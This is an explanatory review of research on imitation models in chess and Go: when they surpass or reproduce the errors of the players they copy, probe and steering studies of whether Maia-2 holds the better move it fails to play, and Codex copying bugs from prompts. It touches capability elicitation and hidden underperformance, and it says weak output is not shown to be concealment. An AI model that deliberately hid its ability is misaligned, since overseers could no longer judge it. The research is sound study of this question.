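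In the other case, several experts each play perfectly in a different type of position and randomly in the rest. With five experts, five equally common types of position and 20 legal moves, each expert finds the best move 24% of the time. The averaged model gives the best move a 24% probability in every position and each other move 4%. If it samples from these probabilities, it finds the best move as often as each expert does, but if it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best move every time.

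Both cases rely on errors being spread evenly over all the available moves. If a shared misconception instead led the four non-specialists to play the same wrong move, that move would have a probability of 80%. Top-choice play would then be wrong in every position and do worse than any of the experts, each of whom is right a fifth of the time. So the theorems show that an imitator can surpass the people it copies, but whether it does depends on how their errors are distributed.

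### Chess models trained below a rating limit

To test the theory, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter language models called ChessFormers on Lichess games from 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. The models received the text of the games, one character at a time, without the players' ratings or a picture of the board. Each then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, whose Lichess ratings the researchers had estimated from games against Maia bots. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

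At a temperature of 0.001, where the models almost always play their top-choice move, those limited to 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. They surpassed their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its data.

The researchers also measured where the gain came from. They took 100 games played by the 1000-limit model at the low temperature, drew 100 alternatives to each move at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised the estimated chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was small in most positions but exceeded 5 points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This pattern fits the idea that averaging mainly prevents occasional large blunders.

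They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same may not be true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. To check this, they measured the entropy of players' choices in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Entropy is higher when players spread their choices over more moves. As they expected, average entropy was highest in the games limited to 1000 and lowest in those limited to 1500.

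This is weak support, because entropy doesn't show whether disagreement is helpful or harmful. It is 0.88 bits whether 70% of players find the right move and 30% blunder or the reverse, but playing the most popular move succeeds only in the first case. Also, positions that recur so often come mostly from openings, where players may choose different moves because several are good. A better test would use an engine to count how often the most popular move at each rating is a mistake.

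The network's limits could also explain the result. The three models were the same size, and two of them reached about the same rating from different data. If a rating of 1500 is roughly the best such a network can reach by learning from game text, the third model would not surpass the players in its data, however diverse their games were. Separating the two explanations would require training larger networks on the same games.

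Artificial data allow a cleaner test of diversity. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of them. When an expert did not know a fact, the researchers replaced it with a random false one of the same type, such as the wrong country. They trained the small language model GPT-2 on 10 million paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' accuracy.

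This confirms that averaging works very well when errors are independent. But the experiment made them independent by design, and Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

### One Go network, two strengths

The choice between sampling and top-choice play also has a large effect in Go. The Go program KataGo learned by playing itself, but in July 2024 its developers released a separate network that imitates people. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, this network learned to predict moves from a large number of human games, by players of all ranks and from different periods. Like Maia-2, it is a single network that takes rank as an input, and it covers amateur levels from about 20 kyu for beginners up to 9 dan. The page suggests using it to decide which mistakes are worth reviewing, since a student may gain little from studying a mistake that even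 somewhat stronger players would make.

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested this network's strength. They set it to 8 kyu, 3 kyu and 2 dan, and matched each setting against a conventional program of about the same rank. In each pairing, the network played 200 games using its top choice for every move and 200 using plain sampling.

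| Stated rank | Opponent | Games won with top-choice play | Games won with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | GNU Go | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| 3 kyu | Pachi, 3-kyu setting | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 2 dan | Pachi, 2-dan setting | 96.0% | 24.5% |

By the standard Elo formula, the difference between the two columns equals about 430 to 750 rating points. The network and stated rank were the same in both, so the whole difference comes from the rule for choosing moves. It is less certain that sampling is weaker than the stated rank, because this depends on the programs playing at their assigned ranks.

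Hsueh and Ikeda use the six-in-ten case to explain why top-choice play is strong. They also tried sampling at temperatures below 1. The network won 51% of its games at a temperature of about 0.83 for 8 kyu, 49% at about 0.95 for 3 kyu and 48% at about 0.83 for 2 dan. Each figure comes from 100 games and is the closest to even of several settings. They found no clear rule for predicting the right temperature from the rank.

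The network's sampled moves landed further from the opponent's last move than human moves do, so in these later games the researchers also shifted probability towards nearby moves. This raised move-matching accuracy by between 1.5 and 6.8 percentage points, depending on the rank, but hardly changed the strength of plain sampling, which won 31%, 37% and 29% of its games.

A network tuned to win half its games against people of a given rank may still make different kinds of mistakes than they do. Lowering the temperature removes some of the scattered errors that people at that rank make. If the network also makes errors that they would not, the two differences can cancel out in the win rate.

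### How one bad move spreads

A perfect imitator that samples its moves should play as well as the people it copies. Hsueh and Ikeda give two reasons why sampled play is weaker in practice. A trained network only approximates the true frequencies of human moves, and a single terrible move can lose a game beyond recovery. If a network wrongly gives disastrous moves a total probability of 1% per turn, it will play at least one in 63% of games in which it makes 100 moves. Top-choice play would never select these moves, because their probabilities are so low.

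Such blunders would not be deliberate, because the players the network copies make them less often than it does. They result from the network's poor fit and the randomness of sampling moves. Hsueh and Ikeda propose excluding moves with very low probabilities, such as 0.1%.

Imitation learning has a related problem called compounding errors. One mistake can lead to a situation that the training data do not cover, where further mistakes are more likely. Suppose a model has a small chance ε of making a mistake at each of H steps, and in the worst case keeps making mistakes after its first one. The first mistake can come at any of the H steps and lead to mistakes at up to H steps, so the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to εH². Doubling the length of the task could then quadruple that number.

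Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, describe how later theory revised the view that imitation inevitably leads to compounding errors. If the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and the total reward does not grow with the length of the task, cross-entropy training comes with a guarantee that does not get worse on longer tasks. The sum of the losses at all steps measures how well the model predicts the whole sequence, so training fits complete games as well as single moves. Real networks may not meet these conditions.

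The guarantee only promises to match the expert, including the expert's mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues asked how much data a model would need to match a "clean" expert if it saw only a noisy version, who follows the clean expert's policy with probability 1 − η and a corrupted one with probability η. When the model learns from fixed records, the amount of data it needs grows by a factor of about

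(1 − η)^−(H+2).

With 10% noise, this factor is about 3.5 for a task of ten steps, 84 for 40 steps and more than 46,000 for 100 steps. Only 1.5% of 40-step records would contain no corrupted step at that noise level, so the model sees few examples of the situations that flawless play leads to.

This seems to conflict with Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' theorem that a low temperature can completely remove a single noisy expert's errors. But they assume unlimited data and that every test question could also appear in training, which is not realistic for positions deep into a chess game.

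The requirement is much milder if the model can act for itself and ask the noisy expert what to do in the situations it reaches. The amount of data needed then grows only polynomially with the length of the task. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with an expert corrupted 20% of the time, and on school mathematics problems, with a teacher model sampling at a temperature of 4. In both tests, models that got feedback on their own attempts did far better than models that only copied records. A database of old games cannot provide such feedback, so models like Maia face the stricter requirement.

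### What a single pass leaves out

Unlucky sampling cannot explain all of the weakness, because strong players also beat models that always play the move they assign the highest probability. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues set their model Allie to play as a 2500-rated player and always choose its most likely move. It lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400.

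Strong players calculate by imagining sequences of moves and replies. A model like Maia produces its probabilities in one pass through the network, which may not be enough to do the same work. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared the ratings of the Maia bots on Lichess. At low temperatures, the weakest networks seemed to outplay the people they imitated, but the networks improved much less than the players did from one rating band to the next. The 1900 network seemed to play clearly below a 1950 level, contrary to the Maia team's statement that every network plays above its band. The exception was bullet chess, in which people have little time to calculate either.

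The pattern resembles the ChessFormer results, where the models trained on weaker players played better than the players in their data and the model trained on stronger players did not. It supports the view that the network's limits partly explain that failure, since averaging can remove scattered mistakes but cannot make up for calculation the network does not do.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues then gave the networks a way to calculate. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of moves, guided by a network's move probabilities and its estimates of who is winning. It usually serves to make programs as strong as possible, but it can also be set to stay close to human play. Roughly, it looks for move probabilities π that maximise

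Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − λ D(τ, π),

where Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, τ is the set of probabilities from the human-trained network, and D measures how far π departs from τ. A large λ keeps the search near the human predictions, and a small one lets it favour the moves it values most.

Searching only 50 simulated lines per move improved the prediction of human moves. With the best setting for each network, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for chess players rated 1100, from 52.4% to 52.9% for those rated 1500, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated 1900. For professional Go players, it rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The larger gains for stronger chess players fit the idea that they plan further ahead.

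The search also made the models much stronger. Most of the settings that Jacob and colleagues tried increased both the accuracy of predicting human moves and the win rate against the original network, and some won over 90% of games while still predicting people better. Both sides sampled their moves in these games, so some of the improvement may come from the search concentrating probability on fewer moves, much as a lower temperature does.

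In its search, Allie predicts how long a person would think about a position and simulates a proportional number of lines, averaging 50 per move. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested several versions on Lichess in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. They grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and compared each version's performance rating with the average rating of its opponents. Every version of Allie except the top-choice one was set to imitate play at its opponent's rating.

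| Version | Average skill gap | Largest skill gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Maia, nearest-rated network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, plain sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top choice at a stated rating of 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 simulated lines for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
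| Allie, search in proportion to thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Plain sampling came within 34 points of 1100-rated players, so it is not always as weak as it was in the Go experiment. It fell more than 360 points short of 2500-rated players. Adaptive search closed that gap and did much better than a search that spread the same total effort evenly. This fits the ChessFormer finding that a few critical positions account for much of the difference in strength.

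Move-matching accuracy barely registered the change, even though adaptive search performed nearly 400 points better than plain sampling against the strongest opponents.

A network that plays in a single pass need not be weak, because with enough strong examples it can learn to reproduce many of the results of a search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe and colleagues also trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. The network's top choices, made without search, solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Human games are weaker and less consistent examples, so the data and the network both limit how well an imitator can play.

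A model may also use more or less of its network depending on whom it imitates. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that raising the player rating given to Maia-3 shifts activity towards deeper layers without changing the model's weights. It compares this with evidence that human players plan further ahead as they improve.

If an error disappears only when someone adds search, it is an incapacity error for the network alone. The network's evaluation of a later position may show that a move was bad, but the network does not use that evaluation when it first chooses a move. Changing the stated rating would not fix the error, so it does not meet the definition of a deliberate one.

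Search can also make a strong program imitate a weaker player. In *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) trained a network to estimate a player's strength from each move. Their search favours moves whose estimated strength is close to that of a chosen rank. In Go, it matched 51.3% of human moves, compared with 42.6% for the best earlier method of adjusting strength, and the results in chess were similar. The network could also identify a player's rank with over 80% accuracy from 15 games, so moves contain a good deal of information about a player's skill.

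### Five ways to surpass the people copied

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) lists five ways an imitator can do better than people: noise, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. The first works by averaging out scattered errors, which can make a model better than the average person and sometimes better than the best one. But a model that always plays its top choice can only select answers that many people would give, so averaging alone does not produce answers that no person could find. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues likewise say their results are evidence of removing errors, not of new abstract reasoning.

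Specialisation works because people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the typical answer to a question about insects will sound like an entomologist, since entomologists write much of the text on insects. This violates the assumption that all experts are equally likely to answer each question, so even plain sampling can beat the best expert. Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% of the time on the other's, and each writes 80% of their answers on their own subject. On a test split equally between the subjects, each expert scores 60%. A model that samples from their combined answers on each subject is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time.

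Abreu and colleagues proved that, with two experts, this kind of gain requires each expert to appear more often in the data, on average, where that expert outperforms the other. In their experiments with fictional facts, a model trained on experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts reached almost perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. The same mechanism can also make a model worse. Cunningham points out that the people who write most about subjects such as conspiracy theories may be the least accurate. A model asked about astrology may therefore answer as an astrologer would.

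Interpolation combines knowledge held by different people. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required two linked facts, each known to a different expert. A billion-parameter language model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on how often words appeared together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. Writing out the step splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could answer, so much of the improvement may come from specialisation.

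A model's priors are its built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others when it generalises from data. If these fit the world better than people's do, the model might detect a regularity that everyone has missed. Cunningham cites research since the 1950s in which simple linear formulas made better clinical judgements than experts. He knew of no clear example from language models, but he explains how a model's answer could depend on the prompt. If a model had learned a pattern in Venus's movements that astronomers did not know, it might still give the astronomers' wrong answer when asked where Venus will be. It might give the right answer when asked to complete a record of where observers saw the planet. The wrong answer would be a reproduced error, since the model could do better with a different prompt.

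Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their judgements but cannot state or apply directly. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. A model that learns to predict their judgements can search for the answer they would rate highest. Cunningham gives the example of a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The comparison may be unfair, because the human writers might not have been trying to meet the same criteria.

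Allie's search similarly uses a learned evaluation to find moves that its initial prediction would miss. Allie learned this evaluation from the results of human games rather than from people's opinions of the positions. So although it learned only from human games, its strength with search does not come from imitating moves alone.

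## Does the model have the better move available when it plays the worse one?

Adding search shows what a network could not find in a single pass. Maia-2, by contrast, plays a losing move at a low stated rating but finds the best move on the same board at a high one, with no extra computation. Its weights must therefore contain what it needs for the better move. *Playing Dumb*, by Jiao and colleagues, examines what happens to that knowledge when the network plays the worse move.

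### Two explanations for one blunder

They ran Maia-2 on positions from Lichess games at all 11 of its rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, giving both players the same rating each time. They kept the 2.28 million transitional positions, in which the model's top choice switches to the engine's best move as the rating rises and never switches back. The study's dataset is the 1,147,280 of these, about half, in which the model's move at the lowest setting was a blunder. The board and the weights stay the same between settings, so only the stated rating can cause the switch.

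Jiao and colleagues turn the two possibilities described earlier into hypotheses. The first is that the network at a low rating no longer represents, say, that a knight is under attack. The second is that it represents the attack just as well, but the information has less influence on the move. The first case resembles a beginner who overlooks the attack, and the second resembles a teacher who sees it and lets the pupil take the knight, although the hypothesis does not require anything like the teacher's intention.

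If the network always plays its top choice, the blunders in this dataset count as deliberate errors almost by definition. The dataset also can't show how common such errors are, because it leaves out positions in which Maia-2 blunders at every rating setting, where errors from incapacity would be found. Jiao and colleagues don't say what share of all Maia-2's blunders at low ratings disappears at a high rating.

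In some positions, such as the mate-in-one puzzle described earlier, the model gives the better move a substantial probability at a low rating, even though it ranks another move first. The experiments inside the network test the stronger claim that the information supporting the better move is as complete at a low rating as at a high one.

### What the probes found

To measure knowledge, Jiao and colleagues drew up 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can check from the current board. For 128 of them, the program checks whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The rest cover forks, pins, danger to the king, open files and similar features. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rated move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rated move did not.

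They then trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each rating after each of the network's two transformer blocks, where the rating affects the processing. Each probe used up to 10,000 positions, half of which contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 ratings was only 0.57 percentage points.

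Training a separate probe for each rating could hide a change in how the network stores the information, because each probe is fitted to its own rating. Jiao and colleagues therefore applied probes trained at one rating to the network's activity at another. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network represents this information in nearly the same form across ratings.

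High probe accuracy can be misleading, because a probe is itself a trained classifier and might learn to work out the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels that the network had no reason to encode, so any success had to come from the probe. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

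selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes on one task, labelling words by part of speech. That supports the use of linear probes by Jiao and colleagues, who report no control task or untrained network for comparison.

The missing baseline matters less than usual in one respect, because the hypothesis is about how the probe's accuracy differs between ratings, not how high it is. But a probe that could compute the answer from a plain description of the board would be equally accurate at every rating, however the rating affected the rest of the network.

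Maia-2's design makes this a real concern. It encodes the board before it receives the rating, so the encoding is the same at all 11 rating settings. The later blocks add their results to this encoding instead of replacing it, so simple facts about the board can pass directly to the final layer. The probes confirm that a low rating does not erase these facts, but that is unsurprising given the design.

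More complex knowledge does seem to vary with the stated rating. Tang and colleagues, who built Maia-2, had already trained probes to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position and its assessment of the pieces. Probes applied after the blocks that use the rating were more accurate when the stated rating was higher. They were also less accurate than probes applied before those blocks, and Tang and colleagues suggest this drop may reflect an adjustment for human imperfection.

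The two studies agree where they overlap. Tang and colleagues also tested two concepts from Jiao and colleagues' list, whether a player has two bishops and whether a player can capture the enemy queen, and accuracy on both hardly changed with the rating. Most likely, a low rating leaves the model's information about individual features of the board intact but degrades its evaluation of the position. If so, the first hypothesis is wrong about attacked knights and partly right about evaluation.

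### Retraining the output layer

Probes can show that a network contains information, but not that it uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change something inside the network and observe the output. Karvonen did this with his text-only chess model, which had to work out the position from a list of moves. He found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's representation from the model's activations. Afterwards, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with about 41% without the change. So the model was using the internal board that the probes had found to choose its moves.

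Jiao and colleagues changed Maia-2's output layer. This layer takes 1,024 numbers that summarise the position, written as a vector z, and gives each move m a score:

score(m) = wₘ · z + bₘ,

where wₘ is a list of weights for that move and bₘ is a constant. The layer does not receive the rating, which can affect it only through z. The researchers froze the rest of the network and retrained these weights to pick the best move.

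As a made-up example of what such an experiment could reveal, suppose that t is 1 when a knight is under attack, and u is 1 when that is true and the stated rating is high. The layer scores a retreat at 0.5t + 2u and a tempting capture at 1. When the knight is under attack, the retreat wins by 2.5 to 1 at a high rating and loses by 0.5 to 1 at a low one. A probe would read t perfectly at both ratings. If training raises the weight on t from 0.5 to 2, the retreat wins at both. But if z contained no information about the attack at a low rating, no choice of weights could make the layer respond to it.

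The researchers trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using only positions in which the concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and the move at the lowest rating was a blunder that did not. They tested each layer on new positions chosen in the same way. In another experiment, described below, they amplified features inside the network instead of retraining the output layer. The table shows how often the top choice was the best move.

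| Stated rating | Original network | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The original network's 14.4% in the lowest band is the average of two settings, one with a stated rating below 1100 and one at 1100–1199. The researchers chose only positions that the network gets wrong at the lower setting, so its accuracy there is 0%. It must therefore find the best move in about 29% of the positions when the stated rating is raised by just one step.

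Retraining nearly closed the gap between low and high ratings and made the remaining mistakes less serious. At the ratings where the original network had missed the best move, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%.

The new layers might have learned something peculiar to the network's low-rated states. To rule this out, Jiao and colleagues trained another set of layers using only states from the highest rating and applied them at every other rating. Accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0%. The original layer already picked the best move from those high-rated states, so the training included no move that the network had missed at that setting. The training could make the layer rely more heavily on the relevant concept, and the signal for that concept was strong enough to use at low ratings too.

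### How much did the retraining teach?

If the retraining taught the model part of the answer, the 82.8% figure overstates what Maia-2 already had available. An output layer has about 1.9 million weights, or 8.2% of the network's total, which is plenty of capacity to learn something new.

The researchers also gave the layer a hint by choosing, for each concept, only training and test positions where the best move deals with that concept. A layer trained on attacked knights can therefore learn to save the knight whenever it is attacked, without weighing that against anything else on the board. It doesn't have to choose between threats, a skill that is much of what separates strong players from weak ones.

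The layers' results on other positions fit this explanation. When Jiao and colleagues tested each layer on positions for the other concepts, average accuracy was below the original network's in every band except the lowest. In the made-up example, a layer with a heavy weight on t would retreat the knight even when the capture wins the game. This specialisation is evidence, as the researchers argue, that the layers did not simply become better at chess in general. It also means that no single retrained layer brought out Maia-2's full strength at a low rating.

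Beth Barnes's rule is that a fair prompt gives no information that would help a human. By that rule, the retrained layers get some help, because telling a novice to watch the knight would help the novice. Changing the stated rating easily passes the test, because it gives no information about the position.

However, the hint does not supply the whole answer. A player who knows that a piece is in danger still has to choose between moving it, defending it and, if possible, capturing the attacker, and only one of these may be best. The layers selected the correct option more than 80% of the time. A linear layer can only reweight what is already in z, so z must contain the information that distinguishes the options.

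Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that better accuracy after training cannot by itself distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. A hidden ability and a missing one can look the same beforehand, and both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much useful information the model takes in during training:

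EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n L(θ*).

Here ℓ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If losses are measured in bits, the result is how many bits the model has learned that help it with new examples.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples, and its average loss starts at 3 bits and ends at 0.5. If the loss stayed at 3 bits for the first ten examples and then dropped immediately to 0.5, the model absorbed 10 × 2.5 = 25 bits. If the loss fell in a straight line over all 1,000 examples, the model absorbed about 1,250 bits. The final accuracy could be the same in both cases, but the first pattern looks much more like an ability the model already had, which took little training to bring out.

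Experiments on language models suggest that very little training can be enough to elicit an ability the model already has. *Bits That Count* reports that in such cases, a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of a performance gap. Jiao and colleagues trained far more parameters, and they report accuracy but not the amount of information absorbed. The number of weights gives only an upper limit on what a layer could have learned, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from teaching the model something new.

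### Amplifying what is already there

Feature steering is less likely to teach the model the better move. Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites Maia-2's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how well each indicated that a concept was present on the board. They then multiplied the top-ranked features by a factor, converted the result back into Maia-2's internal activity, and let Maia-2 finish choosing its move.

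Steering raised accuracy in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%. The same procedure with random features raised it only to 16.3%, so simply disturbing the network does not explain the improvement. The probes' average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Steering therefore changed how the network used the concepts far more than how well it represented them.

For each concept and rating, the researchers tried five options for how many features to amplify and four for how strongly, then kept the combination that found the best move most often in the training positions. Each choice among these 20 combinations adds at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. They ranked the features using concept labels, which contain no information about good moves. Steering still gives the network a hint about which concept matters, but it cannot have taught it much chess. The 42.7% recovery,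 though smaller, is therefore better evidence than the 82.8% that the network already had the information available.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that their results favour the second hypothesis, that a low rating changes how the network uses its knowledge, but they do not claim that this is the only mechanism. The successful retraining of the output layer does not mean that Maia-2 normally adjusts its skill there, since the rating acts in the earlier blocks. They also say that the experiments do not show that language models work the same way, or that weak output reflects deliberate concealment. Concealment would be a much stronger claim than reproduced error. Maia-2's training rewards it for matching a weak player's moves, and hiding its strength would earn no extra reward.

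### A skill estimate that changes the play

Unlike Maia-2, Karvonen's model was not given the players' ratings, but the probe described earlier could estimate their skill from the model's activations. That probe was most accurate at the last layer, while probes for piece positions were most accurate at earlier layers. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board state and some candidate moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it selects.

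To test whether the estimate affects the model's moves, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a "skill vector". Adding this vector to the activations should make the model continue the game as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

He tested the vector on a 16-layer and an 8-layer model playing against Stockfish's weakest level, which he rates at about 1300. Each condition had 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. Some games began from the normal starting position, and others after 20 random moves.

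| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The largest improvement, by a factor of 2.6, occurred only in games that began with random moves. From the normal start, the same model gained less than three percentage points. Karvonen attributes the difference to the training data, where games had an average rating of 1690, above the model's own level. In an ordinary game, the model would already be playing about as well as it could. After random moves, which the skill probe almost always classified as weak play, it would be playing further below its ability.

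We would expect this difference between the two starting positions if some of the model's errors were deliberate in the sense used here. The vector also passes Barnes's test in a way that steering by concept does not, because it is an average over thousands of other games and so cannot contain a hint about the position on the board.

The evidence is less direct than Jiao and colleagues' in other respects. Karvonen measured win rates over whole games, so the results don't show that the model found a better move in the same position. He tried several strengths and sets of layers for the vector and reports the best result for each condition. He also gives no comparison with a random vector of the same size. That matters most for the large drops in win rate after subtracting the vector, which could partly reflect general damage to the network, although it still played legal moves more than 98%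 of the time.

The vector closed about half of the gap between the 16-layer model's results after random moves and its results from the normal start. The rest of the gap may not be due to imitation, because twenty random moves can leave a player in a position that even perfect play couldn't save.

### Does a single pass contain future moves?

A player usually has to foresee the opponent's reply to see why a move is a blunder. None of the 172 concepts covers this, because each describes the current board. Jiao and colleagues suggest studying planning over several moves in future work. If Maia-2 works out the opponent's reply at a high rating but not at a low one, then at the low rating it would lack important information about why the worse move is worse, even though it still detects every attacked piece.

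A chess network can represent future moves without any outside search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero. The network learned from games that an earlier version had played with search, so it does not imitate people. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a smaller version did not. Each puzzle has a single best line that includes at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

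Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle position and on a slightly altered version of it. They copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, a technique called activation patching. If the network's move changes, its choice depended on information in those activations.

The square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important, even though that move was two half-moves away. Patching this square in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, would on average take it down only to about 37%. A probe also identified the follow-up's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with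 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of the player's later moves, up to the seventh half-move, though they grew weaker with distance. In positions with two equally good lines, disrupting a square in one line often shifted the network towards the other. Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching, but in either case the network's choice of move reflects information about later moves.

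Maia-2 is much smaller than Leela's network and was trained differently, so it may not look ahead in the same way. Imitation-trained models may calculate more when they imitate stronger players, given the earlier finding that a higher stated rating shifts Maia-3's activity towards deeper layers. Jenner and colleagues' methods could test this directly. If a probe could read the opponent's winning reply as accurately at a stated rating of 1100 as at 1900, the knowledge would be present in a much fuller sense than the current experiments show.

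Finding the right move inside a network would not show that its error was imitation. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activity of each of Leela's intermediate layers to its output stage, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final output was a different move. Some of these "forgotten puzzles", as they call them, were as simple as a checkmate in one move.

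Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The network still represented the future moves, and a probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

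When the researchers steered one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000, the same change led the network to solve 519 more puzzles but fail 129 that it had previously solved. The network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering can therefore produce correct moves that the network had not already found, so we should be cautious about treating every recovered move as hidden knowledge.

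Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training examples on these puzzles, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the weight, so Leela was not copying a cautious human. The network had learned a general preference for safety that usually helps, but here it overrode a solution the network had already computed. A small change to the network brings back the better move, so its errors meet the first condition for a deliberate error. Unlike Maia-2's blunders, however, they do not depend on the skill of anyone it imitates.

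## Do language models copy bugs and falsehoods when they could do better?

In chess, an experimenter can keep the board the same and change the stated player rating. Most language models have no rating input, so researchers keep the question the same and change the text before it. If a model solves a programming problem after good code but fails it after careless code, the problem's difficulty cannot explain the failure. But flawed text can also make it harder for the model to answer correctly, so what the result means depends on where the researchers put the flaws.

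### Buggy examples before a new problem

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Codex in 2021. They used 158 short programming problems, each with a written description and automatic tests of whether the code works. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution containing a subtle bug. Each prompt contained three solved problems, picked at random from the 30, and the description of a new problem. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. In a third condition, Codex received no examples. The sampling temperature was 0.2, so Codex usually wrote its most likely answers.

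The bugs are easy to miss. One function should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but a wrong variable name makes it sort the letters of the whole sentence every time. Another should list the planets between two planets, but it returns nothing when the one further from the Sun is given first.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. In some prompts, the researchers added a comment telling Codex to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". This helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so without examples it was not writing the best code it could.

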